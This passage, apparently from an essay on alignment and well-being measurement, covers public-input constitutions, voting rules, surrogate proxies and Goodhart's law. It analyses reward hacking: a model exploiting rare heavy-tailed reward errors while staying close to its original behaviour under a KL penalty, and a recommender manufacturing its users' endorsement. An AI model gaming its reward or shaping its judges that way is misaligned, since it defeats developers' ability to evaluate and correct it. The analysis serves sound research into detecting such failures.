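Sanders proposed a larger role for testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to turn it into an argument for the common good. Young wanted groups to value storytelling, rhetoric and greetings that acknowledge the other participants. These changes would help the cleaner, but they would also help a charming speaker with a misleading story, so the panel would still need to check facts and ask how common an experience was.

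The evidence that socially advantaged members don't regularly sway deliberative polls is reassuring about the results, but it doesn't fully answer Sanders and Young. Even if the panel would have reached the same conclusion, the cleaner can fairly complain if nobody took her seriously in a discussion about her own child's health. Letting people write to the panel privately, as participants do with the Habermas Machine, would stop others from interrupting her, but it would also favor people who write well.

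### Whom AI developers have asked

Two projects have asked members of the public how a chatbot should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes one by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The two organizations used the public's answers to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. OpenAI ran the other project, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's views with the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

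| | Anthropic's project | OpenAI's project |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 adults in the United States | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States |
| Main restriction | Some familiarity with generative AI | Able to read English |
| Task | Vote on short principles and suggest new ones | Rank four responses to each prompt and explain the ranking |
| Who or what settled the outcome | A formula that rewarded agreement across groups | OpenAI's internal review |

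Anthropic's participants matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers couldn't select for race because the survey company's tools didn't include it. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people's answers had caused problems in a pilot. This improved the data but left out people whom AI may affect even if they never choose to use it. OpenAI's participants came from many more countries, but a third of them lived in a single country, and people who couldn't read English couldn't take part.

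The organizers also influenced what people could say. Huang and colleagues started with 21 example statements, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants added 1,127 of their own, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and statements they thought irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because the model had no way to do that. OpenAI chose the prompts that its participants saw. It didn't ask them to read the Model Spec and didn't show them the changes it finally proposed.

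Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus to choose among the remaining statements. Software divided the participants into two groups based on how they had voted. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. In practice, a statement needed a score of at least 0.723 to enter the constitution.

Suppose one group contains 70 percent of the participants. If 98 percent of that group and 65 percent of the smaller group agree with a statement, about 88 percent of all participants agree, but the score is 0.98 × 0.65, or 0.64, so the statement fails. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups has less support overall but scores 0.74 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) comments that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Most participants do have to agree, but the formula gives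 the smaller group much more influence than a simple vote would.

But it protects only the groups the software finds. If one in twenty members of a group strongly rejects a statement, their opposition lowers that group's agreement by just five percentage points. Baum raises a similar concern about voting districts, where how officials draw the boundaries can decide who wins.

OpenAI had a reasoning model apply the Model Spec to the same responses that people had ranked, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI cautions that this model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. The company adopted some of the changes that disagreements suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest. It said it kept the final decision partly because participants couldn't see some risks, such as large-scale political manipulation,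 from individual responses. Those risks are real, but keeping the final decision limited the participants to an advisory role.

Neither project shows what the public would think after much deliberation. Anthropic's participants voted on one another's statements without discussing them, and OpenAI says that future work should give people more context and time. OpenAI later wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. Participants in Stanford's deliberative poll on AI did talk with one another, but about a state law rather than how a particular model should behave.

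### Three reasonable rankings and no winner

Even if the right people deliberate under fair conditions, they may reach different conclusions. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik distinguish moral aggregation, which combines different values or moral considerations, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. They say work on aligning AI with human values tends to rely on social aggregation, often implicitly.

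Suppose a health agency can fund one of three programs and asks a panel to choose. The panel has good estimates of what each program would do.

| Program | Patients helped | Quality of life without treatment (1 = full health) | Quality-adjusted life years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip replacements | 500 | 0.7 | 900 |
| Depression treatment | 300 | 0.4 | 700 |
| Migraine treatment | 2,000 | 0.6 | 400 |

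Amira wants to produce as much health as possible, so she ranks hips first, depression second and migraine third. Tom gives priority to the worst off, so his order is depression, migraine, hips. Grace wants to help as many people as possible, so hers is migraine, hips, depression.

The panel prefers hips to depression, depression to migraine, and migraine to hips, each by two votes to one. Its preferences run in a circle, like those of the three voters deciding how much to spend on parks. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If the panel votes on two programs and then votes between the winner and the third, the chair can choose the final winner by leaving it out of the first vote. If she wants migraine to win, she starts with hips against depression, because hips will win the first vote and then lose to migraine.

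Better information doesn't remove the circle, because the three members already agree about every number in the table and disagree about which column matters most. Discussion might persuade Grace to care more about severity, or lead all three to rank the programs along a single shared dimension, which would end the circle. But each already has a consistent ranking and a respectable reason for it. If informed preferences ground value, there may be no further fact to show who is right. An objective-list theorist can say that one of them is mistaken but can't prove it from the table.

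Information can reveal conflicts that people hadn't noticed. Manski gives the example of a treatment that works better for some groups than for others. Doctors can't both treat every group at the same rate and achieve the same results in every group. Someone who wanted to "treat everyone equally" may not realize she has to choose until she sees the data.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a finite group of at least two people wants a rule that turns their individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. The rule has to work whatever rankings they have. Arrow showed that no rule can also meet all of these conditions:

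- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Majority voting meets the listed conditions but sometimes fails to produce a consistent ranking, as the panel discovered. Other rules always produce a ranking but break one of the conditions. One such rule gives two points to each person's first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose three members of a five-person panel rank the programs as Amira does and two rank them as Tom does. Depression wins with 7 points, against 6 for hips and 2 for migraine. If the two who agree with Tom then move migraine from second place to last, hips wins with 8 points, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether the hip program is better than the depression program.

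The theorem doesn't show that group decisions are always arbitrary. A panel may never have rankings that cause trouble, or it may not mind breaking one of the conditions. The theorem also applies only to rules that use only rankings, so a panel that knew how strongly each member cared could use that as well. Baum quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that a "minor, muddled preference" of 60 percent of humanity might give way to a strong, clear one of 10 percent.

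To use the strength of people's views this way, the panel has to compare it between people, which is as hard as comparing the delegates' scores in Marta's parliament. Members also have a reason to exaggerate once they know the scores will decide the budget. Baum adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything. If one person thinks nobody may ever pollute the air and another thinks nobody may ever restrict driving, both would claim unlimited weight. A designer has to cap the strength of their views, which means treating their values as tradable even though they say they aren't.

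### Majority, bargaining and consensus

A majority vote between two options always gives an answer unless the voters are evenly split. It treats voters equally but ignores how much each has at stake. If a proposal would save 600 villagers ten pounds a year each but give 400 other people breathing problems, the 600 can still outvote the 400.

Bargaining reflects how much each side has at stake. Suppose the incinerator would save the village £300,000 a year, and the neighbors would accept the smoke for £200,000. If the village needs their permission, it could offer them £250,000, and each side would be £50,000 better off than without the incinerator. But if the village has a right to build, the neighbors would have to pay it at least £300,000 not to. The most they would pay is £200,000, so the village builds and they get nothing. The incinerator goes ahead in both cases, but how the neighbors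 fare depends on what happens if the talks fail, which somebody has to settle before the bargaining starts.

Bargaining also favors people who can wait. A poor family may accept a small payment for serious harm because it needs the money now. Animals and future people can't bargain, although a proxy could refuse a deal that ignored them.

A rule of full consensus gives everyone a veto, so nobody has to accept a plan they think wrongs them, but in a large group it blocks almost any change. If each of the 1,500 adults in the two villages independently had a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree is only about 22 percent. Without full agreement, the present arrangement continues, even if it harms people. CEV's clauses restricting the AI to acting where people's wishes agree raise the same worry, since leaving things as they are can also be a serious choice.

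Group-aware consensus requires broad support without giving everyone a veto. It works well when the designer only needs a list of acceptable principles and can drop the disputed ones. But a health agency has to spend its budget on something, even if every program is disputed.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, et al., 2024) proposes avoiding some of these conflicts by giving up the goal of aligning one powerful AI with humanity's combined preferences. Instead, people should agree on norms for many AI systems, with each system's norms suited to its role. People who disagree about the purpose of life might still agree that a medical assistant should keep their records private. This approach seems better for most everyday uses of AI, because people can agree on such a norm for different reasons. It helps less when a system's role involves dividing something scarce. Amira,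 Tom and Grace could agree that a budgeting system should be fair and still want it to fund different programs.

Before choosing a rule, the agency could apply several to the panel's rankings. If hip replacements win under all of them, it doesn't need to decide which rule is best. If the winner depends on the rule, the agency should give a reason for its choice other than wanting to fund a particular program. That reason will be more credible if the agency announced the rule before anyone voted.

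## Turning the standard into a target and checking the results

A health agency that has chosen its panel and announced its voting rule still can't convene the panel for every patient. The problem is larger for the video service, which arranges millions of lists a day but might manage to pay only a few hundred viewers a month to think carefully about what they watched. It needs a proxy, an easily measured quantity that it can optimize in place of those considered judgments.

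One way to connect the two has four steps:

1. Collect considered judgments from a sample of viewers, with the usual checks on the quality of their deliberation.
2. Find a formula that predicts those judgments from data the service has about everyone.
3. Change the ranking to raise the predicted judgment, within limits on how far it may move from the old ranking.
4. Collect judgments again, this time from people who have lived with the new ranking, and compare them with the prediction.

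### Fitting a proxy to considered judgments

Suppose 500 viewers each spend an hour looking back over a week of viewing and rate it from 0 to 10. The service then fits a formula that predicts these ratings from minutes watched, films finished, visits the next day and a one-question survey. If people who watched four hours a night rated their week lower than people who watched two, the formula will count the extra hours against the ranking.

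Technology companies already do something similar when they can't wait for a long-term result. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines a surrogate index as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measurements. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which used 200 experiments at Netflix, explains that a single short-term number can mislead because novelty wears off, users tire of a feature, and clickbait works for a while. It concludes that the index was accurate enough for the company to gain more from running many short experiments than from waiting for long ones.

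*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked its index against 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates of a treatment's effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on that revenue. A policy optimized directly for revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the status quo. These results are encouraging for fitted proxies, but they rely on an outcome that could eventually be measured. The service can never observe what a viewer would want after ideal reflection, so it can only check its formula against the best deliberation it can arrange.

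*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the standard method. First, no hidden factor influences both who gets the new ranking and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the short-term measurements capture every way the ranking affects the final outcome. Third, the relation between the measurements and the outcome is the same in the new setting as in the data used to fit the formula.

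The second assumption fails easily. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal users more active and slightly puts off those thinking of leaving. If 900 loyal viewers watch ten more minutes a day and 100 wavering ones watch five fewer, average viewing rises by 8.5 minutes. The service may still lose subscribers, because the loyal viewers were going to stay anyway.

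Optimization is most likely to break the third assumption, because a new ranking is meant to change what people see. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose testing the assumption each time. They study language models graded by other language models, which is cheap but tends to favor long answers. They use a small set of expensive grades to fit a formula that predicts those grades from the cheap ones, then collect a few additional expensive grades for every new version of the system. If the average difference between the expensive grades and the predictions isn't zero, they refit the formula or decline to say how good the new version is.

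The video service could use the same test. Suppose the formula predicts an average rating of 7.4 under the new ranking, but 200 viewers who have used it for a month rate it 6.6 on average after reflection. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 2, chance would typically move that average by about 2/√200, or 0.14, so the gap of 0.8 is far too large to be due to chance.

Landesberg and Narayan's experiment used 4,961 prompts and five versions of a model. Expensive grades for 5 percent of the answers were enough to rank pairs of versions correctly 99 percent of the time. The test also detected a version designed to be unhelpful, whose true grades were 0.31 lower than predicted. But the expensive grades came from another language model, GPT-5, so the experiment supports the statistics but doesn't show how well the method works on human judgments. An average error of zero can also hide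 errors that cancel out. If the formula overrates the new ranking by a point for parents and underrates it by a point for students, the service will find out only by checking each group.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a correction fitted to human scores held up only for qualities that people scored consistently. Where raters disagreed, the correction depended on which raters the researchers had used. A service whose viewers change their ratings from week to week should therefore pay for better deliberation before a better formula.

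### The simplest case of Goodhart's law

Even a well-fitted proxy gets worse when somebody optimizes it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In its simplest form, the effect occurs without anyone cheating or changing their behavior.

Suppose each option has a true value V and a proxy score S = V + X, where X is error. V and X are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If the service picks an option that scores 3, the option's expected true value is 1.5, because value and error have the same distribution and each accounts for half the score on average.

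When the variances differ, the option's expected value is its score multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that comes from value:

Expected V, given a score of s = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the error has a variance of 4, that share is 1/5, and a score of 3 means an expected value of only 0.6. The proxy was right on average across all the options, but it overestimates this one because the service chose it for its high score, and upward errors make high scores more likely.

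Searching more options widens the gap. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options will typically score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. With an error variance of 1, its score is about 4.6 and its expected value is 2.3. With an error variance of 4, the winning score rises to about 7.2 while the expected value falls to 1.4. An engineer who looked only at the scores would think the video chosen with the worse proxy was better.

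Still, 1.4 is well above the average of 0. In this version of Goodhart's law, optimizing the proxy brings less improvement than the score indicates, but further optimization still helps. A designer who knows the variances can discount the score and keep optimizing.

### Heavy tails and errors that can be influenced

That reassurance depends on the errors following a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Suppose instead that each video's score equals its true value, except that one video in a thousand gets 10 extra points from paid fake accounts. The service recommends only videos above some minimum score.

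| Minimum score | Average true value of the videos selected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 |

Being somewhat selective works well, but beyond a score of 3, genuine videos become so rare that the fakes outnumber them, and the fakes are no better than average. If the service treated every score above 3 as a 3 and chose among the top videos at random, it would keep an average of 1.9.

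A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so ever larger errors keep turning up as the search continues. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of value and its tail is sufficiently heavy compared with value's, the expected value of the selected options returns to the average, the same as picking at random, as the minimum score rises. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected value keeps rising for as long as better options exist.

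El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. Which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, but they construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimization occurs.

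Limiting how far a system may move from its old behavior doesn't always help. Developers who train language models often penalize KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues show how a heavy-tailed error in the score can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers receives an undeserved bonus of 1,000 points. A model that produces such answers one time in a hundred raises its average score by about 10 points, with a divergence of roughly 0.08. If one answer in a trillion receives a bonus of a million points, producing it once in 100,000 answers raises the average by the same 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.00015. The model behaves almost exactly as before, and the developers can't judge the quality of its answers from its score.

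Kwa and colleagues checked the scores from two public reward models for heavy tails and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, though the researchers think the errors probably depend on value. A bounded score would rule out the catastrophic case.

Dependence matters most when the optimizer, or someone responding to it, can influence the error. Suppose a filmmaker has ten hours to spend on each video. An hour of research adds one point to the video's value and one to its score, while an hour spent on a misleading title adds two points to the score and nothing to the value. She used to spend eight hours on research and two on the title, for a value of 8 and a score of 12. Once videos are ranked by score, she can spend all ten hours on the title, for a value of 0 and a score of 20. The formula fitted last year's videos well, but it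 fails now because filmmakers know what it measures and can change their work to raise the score.

### When optimization changes the judge

The viewers who rate the new ranking have already used it for a month. If it has changed what they like, step 4 no longer compares the result with an independent standard. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Ruan warns that an economic system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create or narrow. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) points out that public institutions may also shape the aspirations by which people judge what they get.

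Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat a person's preferences as part of what an AI system acts on, like the state of the room or the contents of her calendar. The system tries to improve her well-being as best it can estimate it, but only by means that satisfy certain constraints. One is reflective endorsement:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole course of events up to time T, including changes in what she wanted and believed, and θ_T is her preferences at the end. D is how dissatisfied she is with τ when she judges it by θ_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will allow. D is high if she thinks some readily available change would have made things go better. A ranking that showed her home-renovation disasters all year would fail if in December she wished it had stopped suggesting them in March.

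The constraint improves on engagement because it covers a long period and lets her reject what she chose at the time. Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to measure D, which parts of the past count as changeable, or when T should fall. The choice of T matters because someone may regret a hard course in its third week and be glad of it a year later.

But the system partly shapes the viewer's preferences in December, so it can manufacture her endorsement. The ranking could gradually teach her to love renovation disasters, or keep her unaware of the alternatives so that she doesn't think of any available change. She may also endorse what she watched partly because she chose it, since people tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. And viewers who disliked the result may have left before anyone asked them. If 300 of 1,000 viewers cancel during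 the year and 80 percent of the rest endorse the result, only 560 of the original 1,000 have endorsed it. Procedures that ratify themselves are an old problem, but here the service also has a financial reason to find one.

Kanwal and Tran add other constraints that rule out some of these routes. The system mustn't increase a person's factual errors. It also has a budget for influence. At each moment, the designer compares the preferences the person is expected to have with those expected under some baseline, and limits both the largest gap and the sum of the gaps. But somebody has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education, and concede that a baseline of no intervention works poorly for a person whose existing path includes addiction or discrimination. The budget can also miss large changes. If preferences are points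 on a scale, a system with an even chance of driving a moderate viewer to either extreme doesn't change her expected position.

One could instead require a system to do at least as well as inaction, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran attribute this criterion to Micah Carroll and colleagues, and object that doing nothing always satisfies it and may often be the only option that does. For example, a good teacher would fail the criterion if the pupil could come to have even one set of preferences by which they would rather have stayed ignorant.

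A designer can at least find out whether viewers' endorsement of a ranking depends on which one they have experienced. The service could randomly assign viewers to a year with the old ranking or the new one, then describe both years to everyone and ask them to rate each.

| Who is judging | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers before the year begins | 7 | 4 |
| Viewers after a year with the old ranking | 7 | 4 |
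| Viewers after a year with the new ranking | 5 | 8 |

These invented figures would make the new ranking look very successful if the service surveyed only its users. The full table shows that only people who have used the ranking like it. This doesn't prove manipulation, because people might also like opera only after being exposed to it. The service could tell users how the ranking changed their tastes and see whether they mind, or return them to the old ranking for two months and ask again. If a taste survives both tests, there is better reason to count it as their own. If it disappears as soon as the recommendations stop, the service should rely on the earlier ratings.

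### Acting while the standard is unsettled

Governments and companies have to act before anyone settles which judgments count. In *Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2015) propose that policymakers shouldn't try to settle the question. On their view, which they call pragmatic subjectivism, respect for persons means that policy may not assume any theory of well-being, even a subjectivist one. It should promote what the people it serves see as good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for a follower of Aristotle. Policy should be guided by people's "personal welfare values", the values they see as bearing on their own well-being, and not by their mere preferences. It would therefore count the viewer's wish to be someone who learns things but not her urge at ten at night to see a ceiling collapse.

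This suits a public body well, because it can justify its choices to the people affected in terms they accept. It does less for the poor woman whose husband never let her work if she has come to believe that a good life for a woman is a quiet one. Hersch raises a different objection in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*. To promote people's welfare values, an official has to distinguish those values from people's other values, which requires some theory of what welfare is. A woman who values giving a kidney to a stranger may see it as part of her own good or as a sacrifice of it, or may never have considered the question.

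Hersch accepts that the problem disappears if policy is limited to matters on which people and all the major theories agree. A health agency can treat pain on that basis, but this agreement won't help it much in choosing between treating depression and treating hips. His own compromise is to count experiences that a person endorses and that aren't based on illusion. This draws on each family of theories and excludes the experience machine, but he acknowledges that it still depends on theory.

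Another policy is to keep several measures, which the arithmetic of Goodhart's law supports. If three proxies each have an independent error with variance 4, their average has an error variance of 4/3, and an option with an average score of 3 has an expected value of about 1.3, instead of 0.6 with a single proxy. The benefit shrinks if the errors share a cause. For example, three survey questions that all give higher scores to people in a cheerful mood are closer to one proxy than to three. The measures can also conflict without providing any basis for choosing between them, which is Hersch's complaint about accounts that avoid theory. A designer can treat such a conflict as a reason to stop and consult people, which takes time but is better than settling it with arbitrary weights.

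Some things can stay out of the trade-off altogether. Ruan's theory has thresholds below which a gain on one dimension can't make up for a loss on another. Suppose a new ranking raises satisfaction from 6 to 8 and cuts the average teenager's sleep from eight hours to six. A weighted average of the two might still rise, but the change would breach a floor of seven and a half hours of sleep. Rights to privacy or to leave the service work the same way. A floor protects people even when the designer's idea of the good is badly wrong. But it also rules out a tiny breach that would do enormous good, and an optimizer will tend to push everyone down toward it.

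The remaining policy is to prefer steps that can be undone. Suppose a health agency thinks a permanent reorganization has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 2. A trial that uses up 1 unit of good and shows which outcome would occur has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5, because the agency can drop the plan if the trial shows it would do harm. Kanwal and Tran similarly want a system to protect a person's options when it is unsure what she wants. But a change to software is easier to undo than its effects on people. The service can restore last year's ranking in an afternoon, but its viewers may by then have lost the patience for a two-hour film.

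These policies combine fairly easily. A service could use people's own welfare values to choose its measures, set minimum levels for a few of them, and release each change to a small group first. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support human flourishing, but they also warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize. They contrast a person who authorizes a system to hold her to her own longer-term goals with one whose goals someone else has set. If the viewer herself chooses to allow only documentaries on weeknights, the service can refuse to play a renovation show on Tuesday without needing a theory of what is good for her.

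### Norms for a role, and a preferentist's reply

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy its user's preferences, much as a good solicitor doesn't try to maximize her client's satisfaction. In their view, preferences are a poor target even when there is only one user, because people form them from reasons and values as situations arise, and they shift with the context. A model of the user's preferences can still serve for a narrow task where the user is willing to compare everything on one scale.

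They also think that surveys fail to separate a person's judgment about what a norm requires from her preference all things considered. An employer might prefer that a medical assistant tell him which of his staff are ill, and still agree that a medical assistant shouldn't. Adding up preferences counts what the employer wants, but a norm for the role depends on what he judges the assistant should do. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives an example of what can be lost when preferences are combined. Nurses may learn to focus on care of the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis, and a system trained on the combined preferences of both might suit neither job.

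A preferentist, who thinks that satisfying preferences is what matters, can reasonably reply that we need preferences to criticize bad norms. Some roles have had bad norms, such as the norm that doctors should hide a fatal diagnosis from the patient, and we criticize that one by asking what informed patients would want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people concerned to negotiate the norms, and it is hard to see what those people would base their positions on other than their preferences about how such systems should behave. The preferentist can add that she never meant to trust every choice. Daniel Hausman, as Hersch reports, accepts choices as evidence of well-being only when people have true beliefs about their options, are competent to judge what is good for them, and are choosing for their own benefit. By that test, the man's choice to buy the useless herbal pill is no evidence that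 it was good for him, because he was wrong about what it would do.

The reply shows that informed preferences may justify a norm, but not that a system should optimize them directly. A preferentist who understands the arithmetic of Goodhart's law also has reason to want a medical assistant that routinely keeps patients' secrets, because it will sometimes be badly wrong about when disclosing one would help the patient. Norms are less useful to the video service, since there is no tradition defining what a good recommender does. The service would have to derive norms from viewers' considered judgments and check later whether those viewers still accept them.

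### Signs that a target has failed

A designer should decide before launch what would count as failure, while nobody yet has a successful-looking graph to defend.

| Sign | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy rises and considered endorsement falls | Optimization is now increasing error at the expense of value | Return to the last version that people endorsed, then refit the proxy |
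| The proxy rises and endorsement stays level | The remaining gains are mostly error | Stop optimizing and look for a better proxy |
| Some scores are far higher than any in the original sample | Heavy-tailed errors or deliberate manipulation | Inspect those cases by hand and cap the score |
| Average endorsement holds steady while one group's falls | Errors cancel across groups | Test each group separately and put a floor under its results |
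| Current users approve while newcomers and former users don't | The system has changed its judges, or driven the critics away | Stop expanding it, follow up those who left, and compare with people who never used it |
| Endorsement changes a lot when the same people answer again | They have no settled judgment to aim at | Improve the deliberation, and leave the choice to users meanwhile |

If the endorsement score falls, the service should check whether the new ranking caused the fall before acting on it. People may have had a bad month, or the organizers may have changed the briefing, in which case a control group that kept the old ranking would show the same fall. If it doesn't, the new ranking is the likely cause, and the service should restore the old one before it understands exactly what went wrong, because viewers are affected in the meantime.

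Small samples can reliably detect only large changes. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the service needs about 700 people before the change and 700 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 0.3 points. With 50 people each time, it could expect to detect only a fall of more than a point. A company that interviews 50 viewers and finds no significant drop has therefore ruled out little except a very large fall.

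The service also has to protect the judgments it uses as a check. If engineers adjust the ranking after every round of interviews until the ratings improve, the ratings become another target, and Goodhart's law applies to them too. It would be safer to refit the formula on one group's answers and withhold another group's answers from anyone whose bonus depends on the result.
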